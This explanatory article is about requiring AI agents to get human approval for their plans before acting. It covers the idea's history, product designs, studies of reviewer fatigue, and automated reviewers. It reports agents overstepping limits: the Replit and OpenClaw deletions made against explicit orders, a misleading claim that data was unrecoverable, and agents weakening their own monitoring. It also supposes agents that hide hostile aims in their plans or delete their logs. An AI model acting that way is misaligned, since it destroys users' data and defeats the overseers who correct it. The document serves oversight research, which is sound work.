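# Requiring an AI to submit its plan for human approval before it acts

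## What the approval requirement is and where it came from

An approval requirement is a rule that an AI system must show a person what it plans to do and get their consent before acting. It applies to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. A user can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent may finish acting on a bad idea before anyone checks it.

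Someone gives the agent a task. The agent investigates, writes a plan of the steps it intends to take, and stops at what is called the approval checkpoint. A reviewer, who may or may not be the person who set the task, then approves, edits or rejects the plan. If the reviewer approves, the agent carries out the approved version. A system that announces its plan and continues without waiting for approval has no checkpoint, however detailed the plan is.

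Suppose a hospital asks an agent to cut its data storage bill. The agent searches the servers and finds that medical scans fill most of the space and that many scan files seem to exist twice. It plans to list the duplicates, keep one copy of each scan, delete the others and report the saving. The hospital's records manager reads the plan and might approve it. She might edit it so that the agent moves the extra copies to cheaper storage for three months before deleting them. Or she might reject it, even if every statement in it is true and the saving is real, because she knows that some of the "duplicates" are backups the hospital keeps in case the main archive fails. Because the agent must wait for her approval, she can act on that knowledge before any files are deleted.

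Designers can require approval at different points. Some products require it for each action, such as running a command or opening a file, through what is usually called a permission prompt. An agent working this way in the hospital could ask the records manager to approve thousands of deletions one by one without showing her the scheme they belong to, whereas a plan would let her see the whole scheme. Most proposals also require approval only for consequential actions, those costly or irreversible enough to need a human's consent. Under such a rule, the agent could list the scan files without approval but would need it to delete them.

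### How it differs from other kinds of oversight

Requiring approval is one of several ways to keep a person in charge of an agent, and people easily confuse them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, gives an example that helps distinguish them. A user who does not live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund. One remedy the paper lists is that the company running the assistant could have prevented it from acting without explicit approval.

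The other safeguards would help less in this case. A log of the agent's actions would record the purchase only after the money was spent. Shavit and colleagues recommend logs as a lighter measure that covers many more actions without slowing the system much, and they sensibly conclude that actions people can review only afterward should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. A person or a second AI model watching the agent work could catch the ticket error, but only by recognizing it in the seconds before the purchase goes through. An off switch would prevent the next purchase but would not undo this one.

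Under all of these arrangements, the agent proceeds unless somebody intervenes. A checkpoint reverses this default, so the agent doesn't act until somebody approves. This reversal is the main attraction of the idea and causes most of its drawbacks. If nobody is available to review the plan, the work is delayed, whereas under the other arrangements a harmful action would go ahead.

Shavit and colleagues describe two related measures. One is a periodic "time out", in which the agent stops until a person has reviewed its work and reauthorized it. Because these halts are scheduled, one may interrupt harmless work or come shortly after a disaster. The other measure is to forbid some actions outright, which requires no reviewer. They suggest the control of weapons as a candidate.

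The idea of the checkpoint grew out of a system that only answers questions, but the two differ. A system that only answers questions cannot act, so anyone who likes its advice must carry it out themselves. In the hospital, it would tell the records manager which files looked redundant and leave her to delete them, and she might well notice the word "backup" in a folder name as she did so. An agent at a checkpoint can already delete the files, so one careless click of approval is enough to start the deletion.

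### What a checkpoint should catch

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an engineering post that sorts dangerous agent actions by cause: overeager behavior, honest mistakes, planted instructions that hijack the agent, and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues its own goal.

Each of these could happen with the hospital's agent. It makes an honest mistake if it thinks the backups are waste. It is overeager if it finds that a legal hold protects some of the scans and plans to lift the hold with an administrator's password it came across on the server. It falls for planted instructions if an attacker has left a text file in the archive with instructions to copy patient records to an outside address, and the agent adds that step to its plan. A misaligned agent might plan to delete the logs that record its own activity. The agent could also simply misunderstand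 the order, if the hospital's finance office wanted a cheaper contract with its storage supplier and never meant anyone to delete anything.

Anthropic's post concerns a classifier, an automatic filter that stands in for the human, and says the defense is to block the action in every case. A human reviewer such as the records manager can also refuse a bad plan without working out what caused it. But the cause affects how much the plan will help her. An agent that has honestly mistaken backups for duplicates will probably list the backup folder among its targets. An agent with hostile aims has a reason to leave out the detail that would reveal them. So the checkpoint probably protects best against ordinary error, although the people who first worked out the idea were thinking mostly about hostile aims.

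### From question-answering machines to the "leash"

Those people were writing about machines far more intelligent than any human. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives a reason to accept this severe limit. Groups that disagree about nearly everything in politics and religion could still agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. To build a safe autonomous system, they would first have to settle whose values it should have. Requiring human approval keeps some of this advantage, since the reviewer can supply the values case by case and nobody has to write them all down beforehand.

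The companion paper does not claim that oracles are safe, because people remain open to traps and to manipulation through the answers. One of its suggested precautions is an early form of review, in which people ask only questions that humans could solve given enough time, and thoroughly check a random sample of the answers. The checkers should choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot tell which answers they will test.

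In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI built as a "tool" deserved attention, rather than AI built as an "agent". In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend a small research charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the charity ignored the difference between the two. His model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He described the difference with two small programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including A, its probable results and the other actions that scored well, whereas the agent executes A.

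An approval checkpoint combines the two programs, so that the system calculates an action, summarizes it, waits for a person to approve it, and then executes it. Karnofsky came close to this when he answered the objection that a tool would have to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool could state what data it planned to collect and why, and people could review the plan. Once experience had shown that particular review steps worked as intended, he said, the programmers could let the system skip them. The idea that approval might start strict and loosen with a track record therefore dates back to the original proposal.

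Karnofsky expected honest summaries from a tool because neither of its two steps tells it to maximize anything in the world, so it has no motive to mislead. But that reasoning may not hold once the reader's approval leads to the plan being carried out and the system's success depends on what happens next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity that Karnofsky had criticized, replied within months. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) renamed the tool a "planning Oracle" and listed four components it would need that nobody knew how to build: one that works out what the user wants, one that predicts the consequences of actions, one that searches for a good plan without trying every possibility, and one that explains the result to the user. Yudkowsky thought the last was hard, whereas Karnofsky had treated it as a matter of display. The true explanation for a pawn move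 recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a search through billions of positions. If a program explained why a certain DNA sequence would yield a protein that cures cancer, people might have no way to check the explanation.

A rule that plans must be understandable would require somebody to specify mathematically what the system should aim at when it explains them. A system that aims to give the user accurate beliefs may still do harm with an accurate report, and one that aims at a good outcome for the user may give a false report if that serves the aim better than a true one. Another reply from the time, *Tools versus agents*, describes an AI that is told to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. The choice is easy because the plans are described so bluntly, which means the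 people choosing depend on how well the AI summarizes its plans.

Yudkowsky also doubted Karnofsky's assumption that asking first is the natural way for software to work. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without consulting anybody, because in most cases a person's advice isn't worth the trouble of getting it. Near the end of the post, he admitted that he had thought a good deal about what is gained when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, but had made little progress in stating it precisely.

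Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the checkpoint to AI systems that act. Katja Grace's reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), summarizes the relevant chapter. Bostrom sorted advanced AI into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and then wait for another; and sovereigns, which act on their own to pursue long-range objectives. He noted that genies and sovereigns might have a preview function that describes what the system will do before it acts. He did not think this settled which type was safest. A genie seemed more dangerous to him than an oracle, because anyone worried enough to confine the system could ask for blueprints instead of actions. Grace added that previews may be of little help when the AI is wrong about what people value and has not detected the error.

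Around 2016 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in entries for Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. *Safe plan identification and verification* describes the problem of instructing an AI with a limited task so that it can tell which outcomes would count as success and find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects. It also requires that the user be able to verify, by asking more questions if necessary, that the plan is acceptable. Without this condition, a system could produce excellent plans that reviewers couldn't recognize as excellent and would have to approve on faith.

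Yudkowsky sketched what amounts to the full procedure in the discussion beneath a related Arbital entry, *Task-directed AGI*. The AI takes short-term objectives from people and tries to keep its side effects small. It describes its plans and their probable consequences for people to check, carries them out, and waits while people observe the results and make new requests. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that involving humans in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. He preferred a system that consulted a person only occasionally and otherwise predicted what the person would have said. Yudkowsky thought a system that could make such predictions reliably would probably be much harder to build than a cautious one that asks.

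All of this was theory about machines that did not exist. By late 2023 companies had begun to build agents on top of language models, and the proposal changed. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023), a short talk he described as preliminary and "deeply flawed", OpenAI co-founder John Schulman assumed that alignment had gone fairly well and worried about what would come next. If AI systems outperform people at nearly every job, think faster and cost less to manage, companies will have strong reasons to hand decisions over to them, and armies and governments may follow. Others had responded to this prospect by proposing to pause development or to avoid the kinds of training most likely to prove dangerous. Schulman proposed that developers build capable systems that must ask a human for approval before any consequential action.

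He called this a leash, though he acknowledged that the word was slightly wrong because the model itself would enforce the restriction. His examples of consequential actions were a sufficiently large transaction and a decision that seriously affects a person, such as firing someone. To approve an action, the human would have to understand the reasons for it, its drawbacks and its benefits; just clicking "okay" would not count. The AI would be responsible for teaching the person the relevant background and, if necessary, giving a quiz to check that they understood it.

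Schulman thus made the system that writes the plan partly responsible for the reviewer's understanding. Karnofsky's tool displayed its result in a user-friendly way and left the user to interpret it. Under Schulman's rule, the agent cannot act until the reviewer understands the plan. In the hospital, it would have to explain to the records manager how it had identified duplicates and what would be lost if it was wrong, and she would have to show that she understood before it could begin deleting.

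Schulman thought the idea was challenging but feasible with the alignment methods of the day. He also saw an immediate everyday use for it, since an assistant that asks before it spends its owner's money or gives a password to another website is harder for a fraudster to exploit. He predicted pressure to drop the requirement because it slows things down. In the same month, Shavit and colleagues were already treating human authorization of high-stakes actions as standard practice, but they left open how to give users enough context and how to keep them from approving actions without scrutiny. Ordinary products soon adopted a simpler version, without the teaching or the quiz. OpenAI shipped its coding agent, Codex, with a default mode that required frequent human approval, and later offered a second AI agent to review in the user's place.

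### The main objections

Critics raise three objections to the requirement. First, an agent built to complete its task has a reason to avoid or bypass any pause where a person might stop it. Second, getting approval takes time and attention, which makes the agent less useful. Third, a system clever enough to write a plan its reviewer could not have written may also be clever enough to win approval for a bad one.

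## What a plan must contain and what approving it permits

How serious these objections are depends partly on what the plan must contain and how much approval allows the agent to do. No plan can cover everything an agent may run into. Suppose the hospital's agent will learn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions as it works, such as whether another department still opens a certain folder or whether the cheaper storage has enough room. If every answer could change what the agent should do next, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible courses of action. A records manager who spent a minute reviewing each one would need about 17 hours.

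Many of the answers will probably make no difference, so she could read far fewer. But the agent may discover things that nobody thought to list. Any plan short enough to read therefore leaves some decisions to the agent, and approving it permits the agent to make them.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files under a user's supervision. The researchers chose to write its plans as lists of steps in ordinary language, which are easier for users to understand than computer programs but less flexible, since a program can spell out any number of branches. One sample plan, for making a spreadsheet of the latest papers on AI that operates computers, has two steps. The agent searches an online archive by keyword, then puts each paper's title, authors, date, abstract and link into a file. The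 plan leaves open how many papers to collect and what to do with a paper that only touches on the subject.

Those gaps matter little in a reading list but a lot in a plan to delete medical scans. The plan can narrow them without listing every branch by naming the folders the agent may touch, marking the steps that nobody can undo, and setting conditions under which the agent must stop. The records manager might allow the agent to delete files only in two named folders, and only if they exactly match another copy, and require it to stop if the total passes 50,000. These limits apply in all 1,024 cases and in the ones nobody foresaw. But she still has to choose the right limits. Requiring an exact match, for example, would not protect the backups, because a good backup exactly matches the original.

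### Approving the whole plan, the risky steps or every command

A plan shows reviewers the whole scheme before work begins and lets them supply knowledge the agent lacks. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. Correcting this at the start takes a few seconds, while an uncorrected agent might work for minutes or hours on the wrong thing. The drawback is that the review happens when the agent knows least about what it will find.

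A permission prompt before every command shows the reviewer exactly what is about to run, but not the overall plan. The prompts also take time, and users seldom refuse them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

Asking only about consequential actions cuts the number of requests, but somebody has to decide which actions those are. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible and needs the user's approval, while scrolling down a page never is and goes ahead without it. Clicking a button might be irreversible, since the button could open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so a language model judges whether to ask the user. The model makes this judgment for a large share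 of what a browser agent does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, list as an open problem that an agent told to seek approval before consequential actions may still have trouble telling which actions those are.

A sensible approval rule would count totals as well as single actions. A rule that requires approval for any purchase over $1,000 won't catch twenty purchases of $900, and deleting 40,000 duplicate scans isn't trivial, even though deleting one is.

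Designers can combine these methods, and probably should for anything irreversible. The records manager could approve the plan in the morning, then approve the actual list of files just before the deletion. At the second review she sees facts that did not exist at the first, and she knows what the list is for because she has already read the plan.

### When a changed plan must come back

An agent that discovers something new may need to depart from the plan. Requiring it to ask about every departure would turn the checkpoint into a permission prompt for each action, but if it never had to ask, the reviewer would have approved only the plan it started with.

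A workable rule is that the agent may change its methods within the approved limits, but must return for approval before acting on something new, taking an irreversible step that the reviewer hasn't seen, or continuing after an important assumption has proved false. The hospital's agent can compare the files in any order. If the cheaper storage is full, it should return before renting space from an outside company, since patient records would leave the hospital. It should also return if it told the records manager to expect 40,000 duplicates but finds 400,000. No step has changed, but such a large difference suggests that the agent is counting something else.

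Before each new instruction, Magentic-UI's Orchestrator, the component that directs the work, writes a short assessment of progress, including whether the task needs a new plan. If a new plan is needed, the system goes back to planning and the user must approve it. But the Orchestrator is a language model and can misjudge this. If it treats a detour as part of the current step, the system does not go back to planning, and the user would have to notice the detour on the screen and press pause.

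Approval could also expire. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a second AI model, rather than a person, allows or blocks actions, including requests to connect to outside servers. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation for the product, permission to connect to a server lasts only until new content enters the conversation, after which the second model checks that server again. Applying this rule literally to plans would send them back for approval constantly, since agents take in new content all the time. But the reasoning still applies, because new information can undermine the basis on which a plan was approved.

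### How current products handle plans

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan, while the software normally blocks edits to the user's code. The user can edit the plan in a text editor and can approve it in two ways. One starts the agent in "auto mode", where it edits files in the project without asking and the automated reviewer checks riskier actions. The other has the user review each edit. The user can also reject the plan and tell the agent what to change.

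The option the user picks when approving a plan therefore determines which actions need permission from then on, regardless of what the plan contains. Someone who approves a plan to fix one file and chooses auto mode also lets the agent edit nearly every other file in the project without asking. The automated reviewer may block actions that go well beyond the request, but keeping to the plan is mostly up to the agent. The user has to switch plan mode back on to get another plan to approve.

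Magentic-UI is stricter at the start. The user must press "Accept" or type "accept" before the system acts, and if the user edits the plan, the system produces an updated version for review. Its browser also needs the user's permission to visit any website outside a list the user has set. Research agents, which search the web and write reports, often require less approval. Mozannar and colleagues note that OpenAI's Deep Research began with clarifying questions. These can clear up a misunderstanding, but they don't give the user a plan to reject.

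Feng and colleagues offer a way to compare such designs by sorting agents into five levels of autonomy according to the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the long-term planning and the agent helps on request |
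| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan; the user edits it directly and can take over any of the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent drafts a plan; the user asks for changes and the agent rewrites it |
| 4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan and starts work, and asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and acts alone; the user can watch or switch it off |

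Despite the name, the "approver" at level 4 does not approve the plan. The agent displays it for transparency and carries on. Users review plans at levels 2 and 3. Magentic-UI fits level 2 because its users can edit the plan and take control of the browser, and Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's browser agent Operator at the same level. Claude Code can change level partway through a task. In plan mode it resembles level 2, but once the user approves the plan and picks auto mode, it is closer to level 4. It then works alone, returning to permission prompts if the automated reviewer blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in total.

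The distinction matters because risk management frameworks are starting to adopt the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels and describes a level 4 agent as one that asks for the user's approval only in specified risk scenarios. On that basis, a company could truthfully advertise human approval even if no human had ever approved one of its agent's plans. Feng and colleagues also warn against assuming that level 4 is much safer than level 5. They argue that an agent that needs only one simple approval to go out and earn money poses similar risks to one that needs no approval.

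### Halts that the model imposes and halts that software enforces

All these designs assume that the agent will stop. In a self-imposed halt, such as Schulman's leash, the model stops because its training or instructions call for it, but it can still act without asking. In an enforced halt, the surrounding software won't carry out the action until a person approves.

Claude Code's plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. But if the user started the program with the option to bypass permission checks, the software doesn't enforce the block. The model still has an instruction to plan without editing, but if it tries to edit a file anyway, the edit goes through without a permission prompt.

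Users can also set limits in conversation, but these can be lost. If a user in auto mode writes "wait until I review before deploying", the automated reviewer blocks any deployment until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent thinks the condition has been met. However, the reviewer has to find the limit in the conversation each time it checks an action. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the software condenses the older messages, which is called compaction. If this removes the message that set the limit, the limit may no longer apply. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a "deny rule", which the program keeps in its settings and enforces in every mode.

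Enforcement also has a weakness, because software can only stop actions it can identify. A delete command is easy to identify, but firing an employee, one of Schulman's examples of a consequential action, might take only an email. A filter that allows emails would allow that one too, so the designers would have to require approval for every email or trust a model to detect what this one does. Self-imposed halts therefore remain useful for actions whose importance depends on their meaning. They are a poor choice for deletions, as two widely reported accidents showed.

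### The Replit and OpenClaw deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an AI agent made by the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorized commands and violated instructions not to proceed without human approval. According to SFist (2025), citing PCMag, the agent had a standing order to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters.

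Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's orders are less certain, because the account of them comes from Lemkin's side and from the agent's replies. Those replies are weak evidence, because the agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, and he then restored it.

The warnings had little chance of working. According to SaaStr, nobody could enforce a freeze on Replit at the time, and the test version of the app shared a database with the live one, so the agent was able to delete real records while working on the test version. Masad promised to separate the two databases and add a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. When the user publishes a new version of the app, changes to the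 database's structure reach the live copy only after the user approves them, and Replit flags any that could remove data. The user still has to read carefully, because renaming a column will delete its data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename.

The second accident happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, in February 2026. She had given an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. In her post, reproduced on Willison's weblog (2026), she recalled adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails in bulk. In her screenshot, she asks at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing and orders it to stop three times in the next three minutes, while it keeps running commands. She had to run to the computer to shut the program down.

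Reports differ on how much email she lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of emails, while Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. "Entire" is probably an exaggeration, because one command in the screenshot was meant to delete everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep.

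Yue blamed compaction. She said the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost her order. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, repeats this explanation. It may well be right, but it rests on her word, and Gizmodo reports that the agent later acknowledged remembering the order and violating it. An agent can produce such an admission simply because the user has just complained, so it doesn't disprove her account. Yue was also unsure of the full cause. She had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

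Lemkin's agent seems to have disregarded an order he had repeated many times, and Yue's agent may no longer have had her order in its memory. Software that held every deletion until a person approved it would have prevented both accidents, whatever the cause. Yue's messages telling the agent to stop, like her original instruction, worked only if the agent obeyed them. Afterward the agent said it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". This describes an approval checkpoint very well, but it is one more instruction for the agent to follow or lose. Replit's remedy, which took away the agent's ability to change live data, is much better.

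### What a yes covers

Even when software halts the AI until a person approves, it may be unclear what the person has agreed to. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company tested its automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user allowed. In each case, an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The reviewer let through about nine of them (17%).

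In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of similar ones later. With only nine misses in 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%, even if the cases were a random sample. But Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, which suggests that the problem is hard.

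Agents misjudge consent in the same way. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitor them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

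People also approve more than they realize. Many Claude Code users set standing rules so that the agent won't keep asking about the same command. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had a rule approving anything run through a programming language such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything, including delete files, so this narrow-looking rule approves nearly every command in practice. Claude Code's auto mode disregards such rules.

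Anthropic generally treats whatever an agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, under the current default rules for auto mode, the agent may not tear down a database or similar resource that it didn't create unless the user named that resource, and it may not publish the contents of a sensitive file unless the user named both the file and the destination.

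Plans can meet the same standard when the agent supplies the names and the reviewer agrees to them. If the hospital's agent asks to "remove redundant scans", approval could cover almost any file in the archive. If it asks to permanently delete 38,212 files from two named folders and attaches the list, both sides know what the approval covers, and the records manager has a chance to notice that one of the folders is the backup.

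## The difference between clicking approve and understanding the plan

Attaching a list of 38,212 files protects the backups only if the records manager reads it, recognizes the folder and is free to refuse. Informed approval requires the reviewer to understand what the plan does, why, and what could go wrong. This takes time and attention, and the reviewer must also have the authority to refuse.

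A person can approve a plan without reading it, understanding it, feeling free to reject it, or having time to check it. Suppose an AI asks a records manager to approve a list of folders to delete. After forty routine requests, she might approve the list without opening it. She might read every line without knowing that the folder called ARC2 holds the backups. She might know about the backups but approve anyway, because the finance director has already announced the saving and nobody in her job has ever overruled him. Or she might get the list ten minutes before the storage contract renews, when checking the folder would take an hour. In all four cases, the software records the same approval and the deletion starts.

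Governments faced this problem before companies sold AI agents. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use to make decisions. These policies depend on overseers having the authority to override the algorithm, understanding it, and not relying on it too heavily. Green argued that people fall short on all three. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends without looking for evidence against it. He also thought the policies could do harm, because a human check that doesn't work gives a false sense of security and makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt.

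A plan gives reviewers more information than a score or recommendation alone, so they might make better decisions with a plan.

### An experiment with flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an AI assistant's plans. The researchers paid 248 people to use a simulated assistant, built on OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5, for six everyday tasks. For each task, the assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plans and approve or correct each action. Another could only edit plans, another could only approve or correct actions, and the last could do neither. All participants answered whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

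Three of the plans had flaws. The currency plan combined a purchase and a sale in one step, so the agent made the purchase and skipped the sale. The credit card plan left out a step to look up the full card number, though the user had given only the last five digits. The plan for booking a television repair ended with a step to notify the user. None of the agent's available actions matched that step, and the agent sent the repair request a second time.

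The main measure was calibrated trust. Participants scored 1 on a task if they trusted a plan that the researchers rated perfect or distrusted one that they rated less than perfect, and 0 otherwise, so a group's average is the share of people who judged the plan correctly. The researchers rated plan quality from 1 to 5. A plan got 1 if it missed part of the task, 2 if it had a structural error such as two actions in one step, 3 if a step was likely to trigger the wrong action, 4 if details were missing or wrong, and 5 if it covered everything. Execution accuracy was the share of tasks that ended with the right result, ignoring harmless extras such as an additional flight search.

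| Task | Rating of the original plan | Calibrated trust across the four groups | Average rating where people could edit | Correct results with no human involvement | Correct results when people edited plans and checked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0.11 to 0.27 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 0.11 to 0.21 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 44% | 52% |
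| Set alarms | 5 | 0.80 to 0.97 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 0.82 to 0.90 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 6% | 22% |

On the flawed plans, calibrated trust ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. The high scores on the perfect plans mostly reflect a habit of trusting every plan rather than skill. Half of the six plans were perfect, so someone who trusted them all without reading them would average 0.50, and the four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51.

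Being able to edit the plans didn't make people better judges of them. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their changes improved the currency plan a little, made no clear difference to the credit card plan, and made the other four worse, including all three that had started out perfect. One participant said they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", which was the right decision for the three perfect plans.

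The involvement was also tiring. He and colleagues measured mental load with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Editing plans affected people's ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while checking actions affected their ratings of effort and of how well they had done. People who did both reported a heavier load. Taking part also lowered people's confidence without helping them tell good plans from bad ones.

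These results are weaker evidence against plan approval than they first appear. The flaws concerned how this particular agent converted text into actions. The currency plan listed both trades, so a reader could find the error only by remembering from the tutorial that each step allows one action. The scoring was also harsh in places. People who trusted the credit card plan scored 0 because it counted as flawed, yet the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time with nobody involved. The stakes were low too, since the money was imaginary and a good plan earned a bonus of five pence.

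Most of these doubts don't weaken the evidence from the currency task. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, the AI never produced the right result, yet 80% to 89% of people trusted it.

On the Japan trip, the agent's plan was perfect, but it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking each action raised the success rate from about 5% to about 22%, so a second review just before an important step can catch errors that a review of the plan cannot. Many people would skip that second review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

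### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. Anthropic tested for it in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

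The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer, which judged the same commands, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the automated reviewer had allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue is still the most natural explanation for much of the drop, but it cannot explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands early in a session.

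The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have done them no harm. A developer looking at a command that would erase her own database might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it reported in its announcement that automated review would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. The announcement doesn't give the number of harmless commands that the testers or the automated reviewer refused in this test, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But it also missed 17% of real cases of overstepping, which suggests that 89% may be near the top of its range.

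I would not read 13.6% as the rate for careful professionals guarding their own systems.

Even if their true rate is two or three times higher, constant prompting gives little protection. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day for a year, and one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. Of her 36,500 prompts, 36 or 37 are dangerous. At 13.6%, she stops about five of them and approves more than thirty, answering about 7,300 prompts for each one she stops. At the 5% rate, she stops fewer than two. The automated reviewer, at 89%, would stop 32 or 33. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption. At one in 100,000, she would see a dangerous prompt about once every three years.

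### What approval rates reveal

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts. To tell whether users are inattentive, one would also need to know how many of the approved commands should have been refused.

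The 39% rejection rate for plans needs the same caution. A user might reject a plan and explain what to change because they want the agent to use a different software library or leave one file alone, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous. The rejections do show that many users read plans closely enough to want something different, which the figures for permission prompts can't show. The comparison favors asking people about plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans were approved.

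Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The tester study found a difference in the same direction, but users in these sessions chose their own mode, so the two groups may have involved different people and work. The comparison also relied on an AI model to grade the sessions.

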